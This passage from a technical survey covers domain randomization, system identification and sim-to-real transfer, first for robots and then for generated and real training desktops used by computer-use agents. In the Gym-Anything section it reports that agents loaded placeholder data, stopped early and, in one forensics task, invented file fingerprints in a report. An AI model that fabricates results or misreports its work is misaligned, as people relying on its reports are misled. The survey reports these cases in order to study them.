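### Ranges that widen during training

Akkaya and colleagues developed automatic domain randomization to replace this manual tuning. Every parameter starts with a single value, which for the hand's controller comes from measurements of the real robot. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it compares their average with two thresholds. It moves the end outwards by a fixed amount if the average is above the higher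 threshold, and inwards if the average is below the lower one. The policy therefore trains in harder environments only after it does well in easier ones.

They tested this on the block-turning task, where the maximum score was 50 turns in a row. The simulated test used the manual ranges for every policy.

| Training | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 |
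| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training, the policy with manual ranges scored slightly higher in simulation but only about a fifth as high on the real hand. The comparison favours the automatic method somewhat, because nobody had adjusted the manual ranges to the new hardware. The earlier policy, whose manual ranges did fit the hardware, achieved 18.8 turns, more than the automatic method achieved in two weeks. The real-world averages also come from only ten trials per policy.

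Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width of the ranges as

(1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where d is the number of parameters and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the ends of the range for parameter i. As this measure rose over the course of training, so did performance on the real hand. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so width may not explain all of the improvement.

In a separate simulation experiment, Akkaya and colleagues tested whether it helps to widen the ranges gradually. They trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four widths. The wider the fixed range, the more slowly the policy learned, and the run with gradually widening ranges improved fastest. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would never succeed often enough to learn anything. Group Relative Policy Optimization also learns nothing from a task when every attempt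 at it fails.

The Rubik's Cube was a much harder test. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy carried them out with one robot hand. Each policy had ten attempts at the same scramble, which required 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. After two weeks of training, the policies with manual and automatic ranges both failed to get halfway. The best policy trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It got at least halfway, equivalent to solving a cube that needs only 15 quarter-turns, in 60% of attempts and completed the whole sequence in 20%.

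These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system worked out the angles from camera images instead, the same policy reached the halfway point in 20% of attempts and never finished. The team had also improved its simulation of the hand, which raised performance significantly, so the results reflect better calibration as well as randomization.

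The hand could still turn faces while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. Training had included none of these disturbances. This suggests some robustness outside the training ranges, but the researchers did not measure how often the hand succeeded under these conditions.

### Sampling harder environments more often

Training on a wide range of environments is inefficient if most of them are already easy for the policy. In the spacecraft game, every policy that Mehta and colleagues tested could land with an engine strength above 12, yet uniform sampling from 8 to 20 puts two thirds of training episodes in that easy region. The policy trained this way often failed with weak engines. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range.

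Developers rarely know in advance which environments are hard. Mehta and colleagues' method, active domain randomization, learns which environments to use while the policy trains. It runs the policy in a default environment and in a randomized one, and a second network predicts from the recorded behaviour which environment produced it. The sampling program earns a reward when the second network recognizes the randomized environment, so it learns to choose settings in which the policy behaves unusually. As the policy improves in those settings, the difference shrinks and the sampling program chooses others.

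In the spacecraft game, active sampling came close to the performance of the hand-picked range. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the researchers tested conditions more slippery than any in training, and active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one region. They also tried both methods on two real robot arms, with 125 attempts per method in each setting. Active sampling did at least as well as uniform sampling, and its results varied less.

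Unusual behaviour is an imperfect sign of a useful training environment, because a policy also behaves unusually when the task is impossible. When the range of engine strengths included values below 8, the sampler concentrated on them and the policy became worse. OpenAI's method has some protection against this because it narrows a range when performance at its edge falls below a threshold, but the developer has to choose that threshold.

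Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, optimize performance in the target environment directly. If φ stands for the settings of the training distribution, such as the mean and variance of each parameter, the problem has two levels:

max_φ J(π_φ, ξ_real), where π_φ = argmax_π E_{ξ∼p_φ}[J(π, ξ)].

The inner level is ordinary training with randomization. The outer level tries different distributions, repeatedly adjusting their parameters φ towards values whose policies do best in the target environment. Each distribution requires a new round of training and a new test in that environment.

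Vuong and colleagues tested this with two simulated walking robots, one with 9 parameters and the other with 15. They used a second physics simulator in place of the real world. The optimized distribution improved performance over the initial one by an average of 102% for one robot and 80% for the other. The smallest improvements in five runs were 28% and 19%.

This is good evidence that the choice of distribution matters, because the robots, the task and the training algorithm stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for this method of choosing one, because the initial distribution was a simple default with the same variance for every parameter, and an experienced developer might have started with something much better. The method also uses the target environment's score to select the training distribution, so that score is no longer an independent test of how the policy handles an unfamiliar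 environment.

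## System identification and adaptation to an unfamiliar environment

Vuong and colleagues chose a training distribution by testing the policies that different distributions produced. A developer can also estimate the real environment's parameters from data, which is called system identification, and set the distribution to match. The developer can use the estimates to correct the simulator before training, or a policy can make its own estimates while it runs and adjust its behaviour.

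### Fitting the simulator to real data

In the simplest version, the developer records a real robot's movements and looks for the simulator settings that best reproduce them. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) gives the usual objective:

ξ̂ = argmin_ξ Σₜ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ; ξ) − sₜ₊₁‖².

Here sₜ and aₜ are the recorded state and action at step t, f is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and sₜ₊₁ is the state the real robot reached. Suppose a real puck slides 20 cm after a push. If the simulated puck slides 30 cm with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and 20 cm with 0.3, the estimate is 0.3. *SimVLA* (2026) describes cutting calibration from hours to minutes by running 4,096 simulators at once.

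The recording has to contain information about the parameters being estimated. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), fitting the simulator improved a real robot's performance by 20 to 40% on three tasks. It did worse on a fourth, controlling the tilt of the body, probably because the recorded motions had barely exercised the relevant parameters. With more informative motions, the resulting policy beat all the alternatives on that task too. Similarly, recordings of office work can't be used to model the print dialog if nobody prints anything in them.

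A policy trained on a single best estimate can overfit to it. SimOpt, the method that Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced, therefore fits a whole distribution of parameters. It repeats this loop:

1. Train a policy with domain randomization, drawing ξ from the current distribution p_φ.
2. Run the policy on the real robot a few times and record the observations.
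3. Run the same policy in simulation with thousands of values of ξ, and measure how far each simulated run departs from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the values that gave the closest match, and return to step 1.

The distribution is Gaussian, and φ stands for its mean and covariance. Step 4 looks for new settings φ′ that achieve

min_φ′ E_{ξ∼p_φ′}[D(τ_ξ, τ_real)] subject to KL(p_φ′ ‖ p_φ) ≤ ε,

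where τ_ξ and τ_real are the simulated and recorded observations and D is the discrepancy between them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The limit ε keeps each update small, because the policy trained only on the old distribution and may behave erratically far outside it.

SimOpt compares simulated observations with real ones and doesn't need a score from the real robot, so the real success rate is a more independent test of SimOpt than of Vuong and colleagues' method.

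Chebotar and colleagues tested SimOpt on two robot arms. One had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole, and at first it missed. After two rounds of SimOpt, with three real runs in each, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. The other arm had to open a drawer and succeeded in all 20 trials after one round.

They also compared SimOpt with wide randomization in a simulated version of the drawer task. The policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but not when it varied by 10 cm. Starting from a narrow distribution, SimOpt reached a cabinet 15 cm away in three rounds and one 22 cm away in five. But the resulting policy suits that particular cabinet, whereas a desktop agent has to work on thousands of different machines. A developer would therefore need to fit both individual machines and the variation among them.

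### Keeping several explanations

Different parameter values can produce the same behaviour. In the peg task, for example, more damping in the arm's joints can make up for an error in their compliance. Bayesian methods keep every plausible explanation, weighted by its probability. They start from a prior distribution p(ξ) and compute the posterior

p(ξ | x_real) ∝ p(x_real | ξ) p(ξ),

where x_real summarizes the real runs. The term p(x_real | ξ) is the difficulty, because a simulator can generate runs but usually can't calculate how probable a given run was. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, avoid calculating it. They run the simulator with many values of ξ and train a model to predict a distribution over ξ from the resulting behaviour. They then give the model the real behaviour. In a test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the method found that a long, light pole and a short,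 heavy one could both explain the data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes this ambiguity as a general feature of the problem.

Ramos and colleagues also tested when the extra information matters. A robot arm had to move a puck to a target without knowing the friction. A policy trained on a wide uniform range of friction values did remarkably well when the arm could push the puck repeatedly, because it could see and correct its errors. The same policy did very poorly when the arm had to slide the puck to the target in one shot, and a policy trained on the posterior did better near the true friction value. All these tests were run in simulation, and the "real" data was simulated too.

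Even a well-fitted simulator misses effects that its parameters can't express. In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) estimate the remaining errors as well as the parameters, covering errors in the robot's motion and in its map of the ground. They tested a wheeled robot with a broken front axle on snow, mud and wet grass. Fine-tuning the policy on real data alone gave a 26% success rate. Fine-tuning it in a simulator with calibrated physical parameters gave 52%, and also modelling the remaining errors gave 70%. Each method had 27 runs, so the last improvement amounts to five more successful runs.

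### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Each round of SimOpt takes several minutes of training, but a walking robot that steps onto ice has to adjust in a fraction of a second. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that does all its training in simulation and lets the robot adapt without further training.

At first, the simulator gives the policy the true conditions as 17 numbers, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them into eight numbers, z. Another network, the base policy, chooses the next joint positions from z and the robot's current state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to represent the aspects of the conditions that affect which action is best.

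A real robot can't look up these numbers, so a third network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. This is possible because the same motor command produces a different movement on ice or under a heavy load. The simulator supplies the correct z for each example, and training minimizes the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖². During this stage, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data includes stumbles as well as smooth walking.

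Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with conditions slightly more extreme than those in training:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 conditions directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Policy given the correct z | 76.2% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation closed about four fifths of the gap between plain randomization and a policy that was given the true conditions, such as load and motor strength. Estimating these conditions exactly worked worse than ignoring them, probably because exact estimates are hard to make and the task doesn't require them. If two combinations of load and motor strength require the same movement, the robot doesn't need to distinguish them.

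The real robot weighed 12 kg and could carry up to 12 kg, although the training loads only went up to 6 kg. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, despite never training on stairs. The indoor comparisons had only five trials per method and left out plain randomization to avoid damaging the robot. They therefore show that the adaptation module helps this policy, but not how much better the whole method performs than plain randomization on real terrain.

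Later systems adapt to larger changes. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot adjusted within half a second to a locked leg and a 5 kg load, conditions in which non-adaptive methods failed. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single policy that controls many legged and wheeled robots by using a long history. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes a system that uses its earlier attempts with an unfamiliar rope to adjust its movements without changing its network weights.

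*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that history-based methods learn correlations between past movements and hidden conditions without learning to predict what an action will do. It proposes instead to train the policy further on a learned model of the new conditions, which may lie outside the original training range.

### A command in one of two menus

A simple desktop task shows when memory helps. Suppose a command is in the left menu on half of all desktops and in the right menu on the other half, and nothing on the screen shows which. With a single try, every policy succeeds half the time, however varied its training was.

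If the agent can close the wrong menu without harm, it never needs more than two tries. It needs one try half the time and two the other half, so the mean is 1.5.

An agent may need memory to adapt to an unfamiliar desktop. This is the case if a command is in the left menu on half of the desktops and in the right menu on the others, and the screen looks the same after the agent closes the wrong menu as it did at the start. A policy that considers only the current screen has to choose a menu the same way both times. If it always opens the left menu, it never finds the command on half of the desktops. If it chooses at random each time, it needs two tries on average and fails a quarter of the time when it has only two.

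The benefit of memory grows with repeated use. An agent that remembers where it found the command needs 10.5 tries on average to use it ten times, while one that chooses at random needs 20.

Now suppose that opening the wrong menu deletes the file. An agent with memory learns from this mistake where the command is, but the file is already gone. It therefore succeeds half the time, the same as an agent without memory. To do better, it needs either a safe way to find the command before choosing a menu, such as a help page, or a backup of the file.

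### The theorem of Chen and colleagues

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind. Their simulator is a class of M environments that share states and actions but respond differently to those actions. The real environment is one of them, and the agent doesn't know which. Training weights every environment equally and is assumed to find the policy π_DR with the highest average return among all policies that can use their history. Each episode lasts H steps.

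They define the gap as

Gap(π) = J(π*, ξ_real) − J(π, ξ_real),

where π* is the best policy for the real environment. This differs from the reality gap G, which compares one policy's scores in two environments. Here the comparison is with an agent that knew the real environment from the start.

The main assumption is that, from any state, a suitable policy can reach any other state in at most D steps on average. No mistake is then permanent. Under this assumption,

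Gap(π_DR) = O(D √(M³ H log(MH))),

where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The largest possible gap is H, but this bound grows only slightly faster than √H. Ignoring the logarithm, making the episode 100 times as long raises the bound by a factor of ten, so the bound on the loss per step falls to a tenth.

Chen and colleagues get a stronger result if the environments are easy to tell apart. Suppose that for every pair of environments, there is some state and action for which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. With S states, the bound is then

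O(D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴),

which grows much more slowly with H. Without this separation, no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than √(DMH).

The first step of the proof assumes a policy that explores to find out which environment it is in, then acts accordingly, and loses at most C in each environment. Its average loss is therefore at most C. Since π_DR has the highest average return, the average loss of π_DR is also at most C, so its losses across all M environments add up to at most MC. No loss is negative, so the loss in the real environment can't exceed MC. The rest of the proof constructs an exploring policy with a small enough C. That policy needs memory to use what it has found out. Without memory, a policy may keep losing a fixed share of the reward at every step, which makes the gap proportional to H.

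Chen and colleagues also show why mistakes have to be reversible. They construct a task that begins with a choice among M options. Only one option leads to any reward, and the agent cannot go back and choose again. The trained policy chooses wrongly with probability 1 − 1/M, and the gap is again proportional to H. The case of the deleted file is an example of this task with M = 2.

The bound for infinitely many environments also requires the policy's return to change smoothly with the parameters near the real environment. It gets worse as training becomes less likely to sample an environment close to the real one. This smoothness is doubtful for software, which changes in discrete steps. But a list of program versions is finite, so the bound for a finite number M of environments may fit better.

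This theorem explains why varied training can teach a policy to adapt, but it guarantees very little for a typical desktop task. If D = 5 and M = 10, and we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound is below the worst possible gap only for episodes longer than D²M³ = 25,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy and that the user's machine exactly matches one of the training environments.

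### Matching training desktops to real use

System identification is in some respects easier on a desktop than on a robot, because an agent can look up the software version, display settings and language directly. With users' consent, a developer could collect this information and sample training desktops in the proportions found among users.

Sampling whole configurations would be better than drawing each setting separately, because separate draws would lose real combinations, such as a language with long words on a small screen, and create others that nobody uses. If configurations were sampled in exact proportion to their real use, one that 1 in 1,000 users has would appear only about ten times in 10,000 training episodes. A developer who wants robust competence might therefore set a minimum share for each configuration.

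Settings also don't show whether a mailbox is crowded or a network is unreliable. These conditions correspond to the leftover errors that Yu and Liu had to estimate separately. There seem to be no published comparisons of usage-based and uniform sampling for desktop agents, so the evidence for this method still comes mainly from robotics.

### Exploring a program in advance

An agent can also explore an unfamiliar program before it receives a task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OSExpert*, built a system that does this by depth-first search. It tries one menu item, follows whatever opens until there is nothing further to try, and then goes back for the next by restarting the program and replaying the recorded actions up to that point. It saves the steps for each function that works and records the functions it repeatedly failed to use.

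Restarting undoes mistakes, so the agent can delete a test file while exploring and learn which menu is dangerous before it works on a user's files.

Existing agents succeeded on at most about 10% of long tasks, while OSExpert succeeded on around 30%. The test included Tableau, a data-analysis program rare in agents' training data, and a word processor the researchers designed with an unusual layout. OSExpert also had a faster planner and a library of precise mouse actions, so exploration may not account for the whole improvement.

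Other methods use exploration to train the agent further. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that practises in unfamiliar software while a second model keeps a guidebook and uses it to set new tasks. The system in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) generates practice tasks from a record of random exploration. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) uses the program's documentation to reduce the need for human demonstrations.

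An agent's stored knowledge of a program can become outdated when the program changes. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) therefore trains agents with stored knowledge that varies in reliability.

### Adapting during the task

Rapid Motor Adaptation works within a single run, but there is much less evidence that computer-use agents can do the same. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, with six small tasks in which agents may have to discover how the interface behaves.

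In one task, ten identical-looking items each reveal a message when the cursor moves over them, and the agent must click the item with a particular message. This resembles the menu example with ten options and harmless mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and two other general-purpose models succeeded in all 150 episodes. Of six agents specialized in operating screens, one succeeded 93% of the time and the other five succeeded between 8% and 15% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

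Agents did much worse when they had to work out how their own movements affected the screen. One task was to drag a shape into its outline. With ordinary mouse control, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 always succeeded. In a second version, the cursor stayed in the centre while the view moved, and the same mouse movement shifted the shape by a different amount in each episode. An agent could discover the amount by making one movement and comparing the screen before and after. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 2% of episodes and Claude Opus 5 in none. Some agents moved and then pressed the mouse button without checking what the movement had done.

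Lu and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra to explore first and explained that the view would move. Its successes in the dragging task rose from 1 to 11 out of 50. Because they gave both hints together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from exploring. The change of viewpoint may also explain part of the original failure.

Training made a much larger difference. After learning from demonstrations of small movements and corrections, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 41.3% of episodes of the harder dragging task. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 92.0%. The model also became better at matching the size of its movements to the response in each episode, with the correlation rising from 0.61 to 0.80. These results show that a model can learn to adapt within an episode, but they don't show that the skill carries over to ordinary programs, because training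 and testing used the same kinds of task.

Phone apps provide a more realistic but narrower test. *Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on screenshots from 55 apps, asking for the next action towards a given target. The agents were right 90.1% of the time when they only had to click a visible target, but 42.9% when they had to swipe to bring it fully into view. In 83.7% of the failures, they clicked something else that was already visible. Marking the scrollable areas and prompting agents to consider swiping raised the completion rate on full tasks from 64.8% to 82.7%. This suggests that much of the problem was failing to recognize the need to explore. The screenshot test recorded only one action, so it can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake and recovered.

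Liu, Wang and colleagues found that agents working in full desktop programs often relied on trial and error and took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. Their study predates the strongest current models and doesn't separate adaptation from general skill.

No controlled test of adaptation in real desktop software seems to exist yet. A tester could move a command to an unexpected menu and give the agent a task that requires the command several times. An agent that adapts would search once and then go straight to the right menu. Repeating the task with the earlier steps removed from the agent's history would show how much of the improvement came from memory.

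## How varied training desktops are built

A developer building varied training desktops first has to decide what to vary, and the table below lists eight axes of variation. For training, it matters whether a change affects only a desktop's surface or also its structure or function. After a surface change, the agent can still complete the task with the same steps on the same controls. After a structural change, the agent needs different steps, for example because a command has moved to another menu. A functional change alters what the program can do or what an action does.

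| Axis | Example | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Theme and fonts | Dark background, larger text | Surface |
| Layout | The toolbar is at the side, or a command is in a submenu | Surface if controls only move, structural if the steps change |
| Stored content | A mailbox holds 12 messages or 12,000 | Structural if the agent has to search instead of scroll |
| Starting state | The document is open, or another program covers it | Structural |
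| Program | One office suite or another | Structural and functional |
| Operating system | Linux, Windows or Android | Structural and functional |
| Timing and errors | Saving takes ten seconds, or fails | Functional |
| Task wording | "Double-space this" or "set line spacing to 2" | Surface |

One sequence of steps can in principle work with every theme, just as one robot policy can suit every wall colour. Surface changes can still cause failures, as the more compact phone display did in the AndroidReality tests. No fixed sequence works for every menu structure, so the agent has to read or search the menus. Training on a thousand themes for the same word processor would give it no practice at this.

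### SoftwareGym's generator

Developers have the most control over these axes when they write new programs for training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, describe an automated system that has produced 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, including mail programs, spreadsheets, code editors and video players. AI models do the design, programming and testing:

1. One model writes a functional specification for a category. For each function, it lists where the user starts, what the user does, how the program's state should change and what should appear on the screen.
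2. Another model plans several interface styles for the same functions. Every pair of styles has to differ in at least two of four respects: navigation, arrangement of the screen, the way users browse items, and the placement of commands.
3. Separate models turn each style into a detailed blueprint. The system compares the blueprints and replaces near-duplicates.
4. A coding model builds a working program from each blueprint, and a second one checks the code against the list of functions and fills any gaps.
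5. An agent tests the running program with mouse and keyboard. The coding models use its reports to repair failures, producing up to three versions in all.

Interfaces vary within a category but the intended functions stay the same, which makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent can sort a table in one generated spreadsheet but not in another, the likely cause is the interface or a bug, since the agent evidently understands sorting.

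To find near-duplicates, the system represents each blueprint as a tree. The window is at the root, and panels, buttons and other controls branch off according to which element contains them. The system removes all text, colours and fonts. The tree-edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of elements that one has to insert, delete or substitute to turn one tree into the other. Dividing by the size of the larger tree gives

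dᵢⱼ = min{1, TED(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) / max(|Tᵢ|, |Tⱼ|)},

where |T| is the number of elements in tree T. If two designs have 20 elements each and are nine edits apart, the distance is 0.45. The system requires at least 0.60 between every pair. If any pair falls short, it redesigns the blueprint with the smallest average distance from the rest. Two designs that differ only in theme have a distance of zero.

The diversity score of a set is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100. Jin and colleagues used it to test whether the style planning was necessary. For each category, they generated ten blueprints with the full method and ten with a simpler one, which told the model only that the ten layouts should differ. The average score was 83.6 with the full method and 4.9 with the simpler one. In every category, the simpler method produced at least one pair with identical trees. Asking a model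 for variety evidently produces little of it. The 0.60 threshold accounts for part of the difference, however, because a set that passes it can't score below 60. The scores also apply only to blueprints, not to finished programs.

Across the library, the mean pass rate on the interface tests rose from 54.9% for the first versions to 81.1% for the second and 91.5% for the third. In a separate experiment with 36 programs, two rounds of repair raised the pass rate from 50.4% to 83.1% when the coding models had the test reports, but the rate ended at 48.8% when they had only the source code.

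The final 91.5% is probably an optimistic estimate of how well the programs work. The system writes the tests once, from its own list of functions, and reuses them after each repair, so a program can improve on the tests without improving as much elsewhere. A test can also fail because the agent didn't find a control. If the coding model then makes the control more obvious, it may remove some of the difficulty that an unusual layout is supposed to provide.

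In a sample of 20 programs, producing one took an average of 237 minutes and 1,718 model calls, and cost an estimated $70.76. At that rate, the whole library would cost about $12,900.

### Starting from existing software

Existing programs already differ in many ways, so using them adds variety that doesn't have to be generated. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) set up 200 programs on Linux, Windows and Android, including medical imaging tools and business management systems. They chose the programs partly by estimating how much economic activity depends on each. For each program, one script installs it, another loads realistic data and settings, and a third sets up the starting state for a particular task. All tasks for a program share the first two scripts, so its version, settings and basic data stay fixed while the starting state varies.

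Preparing one program by hand often takes weeks of expert work. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the job to AI agents, which often stopped early, loaded placeholder data or left the program on the wrong screen. The researchers therefore required each agent to supply screenshots and logs for another agent to inspect. Inspection worked better when a different model did it. When the same model did both jobs for OpenELIS, a laboratory records system, it accepted the patient data as realistic. A different model found that the records were written into the set-up script, although comments there credited international health bodies.

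A model checks whether an agent has succeeded by going through a recording of the run with a checklist. It also has information that the agent doesn't receive, such as the true location of a tumour in a scan. On 60 runs, its verdicts agreed with human ones 93.3% of the time. Automatically written scripts that inspected the final state agreed only 43.3% of the time, mainly because many couldn't read the programs' data formats. A run scores zero if the agent bypasses the intended software or makes up an answer. In one forensics task, for example, an agent followed the correct procedure but invented the file fingerprints in its report.

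Aggarwal and colleagues ran more than 400 environments at once on 1,600 processors, or about four per environment, which is a moderate amount of computing power for a system of this size.

*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gets much of its variety from files. It uses 44 desktop programs and the operating system, all in fixed versions on Ubuntu, with a library of authentic documents, images, recordings and code. A graph links each type of file to the programs that can open it. Two of the programs can open slide presentations, so 1,000 presentations would give 2,000 starting states but only two interfaces.

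A configuration file also sets how often each kind of starting state occurs. For example, the code editor PyCharm opens empty about 10% of the time and with a file or project the rest of the time. This applies domain randomization to stored content and starting state, and the developer chooses the distribution directly.

One agent then explores the desktop without typing anything and proposes a task that suits what it finds. It has a record of the functions earlier tasks used, so it doesn't keep reusing them. A separate agent writes the check, usually a script that inspects the final files, and can't change the task to make checking easier. The checks allow any route to the result, including running code. For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues used more than 100 virtual machines, in addition to the commercial models that generated and reviewed the tasks.

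*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) combines real desktop programs with imitation web services. The imitations reproduce how people use well-known products, but developers can load any data into them, then inspect and reset it. One imitation can therefore support many tasks with different data, although its design stays the same. The desktop programs range from office software to scientific and engineering tools, and they contain realistic files. Some tasks leave out necessary information, so the agent has to ask a simulated user for it.

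This is by far the largest of these projects, with about 40,000 tasks and access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors. Programs check the final state of each task and can give partial credit. For long tasks, they also check the state at the end of each phase. The next phase can start from a saved copy of that state, so developers can build and test a long workflow one part at a time.

Yang and colleagues compared eleven recent systems for generating tasks and environments. Only *Gym-Anything*, *Qwen-CUA* and *OS-Helix* extended both the range of programs and the supply of realistic files. Even these three vary display settings, response times and errors much less systematically than they vary programs and content. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system can't cover the software versions and personal configurations on real users' machines, and recommend broader randomization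 of both.

### Fidelity and control

In a program written for training, a developer can put any command anywhere, start from any state and record exactly what the agent changed. But the program may be simpler than real software or behave differently. A real program avoids these problems, but the developer can usually vary only what its settings allow. A photo editor may offer three themes and no way to rearrange most of its menus. Its files may also be hard for a checking script to read, as Aggarwal and colleagues found.

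An agent trained on real software may still not practise on the programs people use at work. *Gym-Anything* excludes programs that require a paid licence or an institutional account, and replaces them with free ones from the same category. Aggarwal and colleagues made about 429 substitutions when drawing up a longer list of about 488 programs. They say it is an open question how well performance on the free program predicts performance on the commercial one.

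Li and colleagues also describe environments that replace the ordinary program with a neural network that predicts the result of each action. Such a network can generate new situations without limit, but it is less reliable than conventional code. It might show a file as saved on one screen and missing on the next, which would make training and checking difficult.

Since these weaknesses differ, a mixture seems sensible. *Qwen-CUA* uses web imitations because their state is easy to check and desktop programs because the interaction is realistic. Generated programs like SoftwareGym's could add many different layouts for the same functions, which web imitations and desktop programs both lack.

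### Impossible tasks and tasks already done

Automatic generation produces many faulty tasks. An instruction may refer to a file that the set-up script never created, or to a command that the program doesn't have. Every attempt then fails, and the agent learns nothing from the task. In a test, such tasks lower every agent's score and make differences between agents harder to see.

A task that is already complete at the start can do more damage. If the agent has to turn on dark mode but the desktop starts in dark mode, an agent that stops immediately passes, while one that finds the switch and clicks it fails. Training on such tasks makes the agent more likely to do nothing. Random settings will regularly produce these cases unless the developer excludes them. For example, if a desktop starts in light or dark mode with equal probability, regardless of the task, about half of the tasks that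 ask for dark mode will already be complete.

Yang and colleagues run each check before the agent has done anything, to catch checks that award points for no work. If the score isn't zero, the system has to rewrite the check or discard the task. A separate model also judges whether the instruction is clear and achievable. The researchers generated 8,880 tasks and, after filtering, collected training runs from 5,416 of them.

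A task can start with a zero score and a sensible screen but still be impossible. Aggarwal and colleagues check generated tasks by comparing a screenshot of the starting state with the instruction. In a trial on ten programs, 88.9% of tasks passed when the model had carefully prepared examples to follow, and 55.2% passed when it had none. They did not complete every task themselves, so they can't guarantee that all of them are solvable.

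Jin and colleagues use a stricter rule, which limits each training task to functions that the test agent has already used successfully in the same program. This avoids most broken functions, although two functions that work separately may still conflict when a task combines them.

The strictest rule would keep only tasks that some agent has completed. That would prove each task is possible, but it would also remove the tasks and layouts that current agents can't handle, which may be the ones they most need to practise. A solution from a person or a script can show that a task is possible without this bias. For their 120-task test set, Jin and colleagues start from the desired result, work out the steps to reach it and then build a starting state that supports those steps.

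### What a diversity score leaves out

SoftwareGym's tree distance measures one kind of structural difference and misses many functional ones. Because it ignores text, swapping the "Save" and "Discard" buttons in a dialog box gives a distance of zero. Response times, error messages and stored files don't affect it either. Putting the same buttons inside extra panels without visible borders would raise the distance without changing the screen.

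Yang and colleagues measure how varied task instructions are by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. By this measure, their generated tasks are more alike than OSWorld's. But tasks with similar instructions can require different work, since "export this as a PDF" may take two clicks in one program and a search through several menus in another.

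A coverage measure compares a set with an outside list, whereas both of these measures compare the items in the set with one another. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, report that their programs cover all 22 major occupational groups in US statistics. Jin and colleagues listed the functions of real programs in eight categories and found that passed tests in their generated programs covered an average of 78.8% of those functions. They count a function if any generated program in the category has it, so a single program may offer far fewer. A coverage figure also depends on what is listed. Checking programs against a list of functions, for instance, can't show whether they all present those functions in the same way.

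This is a particular risk when all the programs come from one generator. SoftwareGym uses GPT-5.5 to design and write its 182 programs, all built with the same interface toolkit, Avalonia. Programs with very different layouts may still have the same style of drop-down list, the same keyboard shortcuts and similar wording in their warnings. Jin and colleagues criticize web-based environments because shared browser technology limits how the programs can work, and a shared desktop toolkit may impose limits too.

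Suppose every program from a generator puts the confirming button on the right of its dialog boxes. An agent could then complete tasks in a thousand programs by always clicking on the right, but it would cancel the user's work in a real program with the buttons reversed. The thousand programs could still have a diversity score above 80. Another thousand from the same generator wouldn't expose the problem, but a few from a different toolkit might.

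Developers could look for such conventions by counting how often each one occurs in the generated programs and in a sample of real ones. They can also test the trained agent on software that the generator didn't produce. Jin and colleagues did this with OSWorld, and the agent improved there, which suggests that at least some of what it learned was not specific to the generator.

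## Training on many applications and testing on unseen ones

Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, shaped expectations about how much variety an agent needs in training. A program generates the levels of each game at random, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so agents with more levels spent less time on each.

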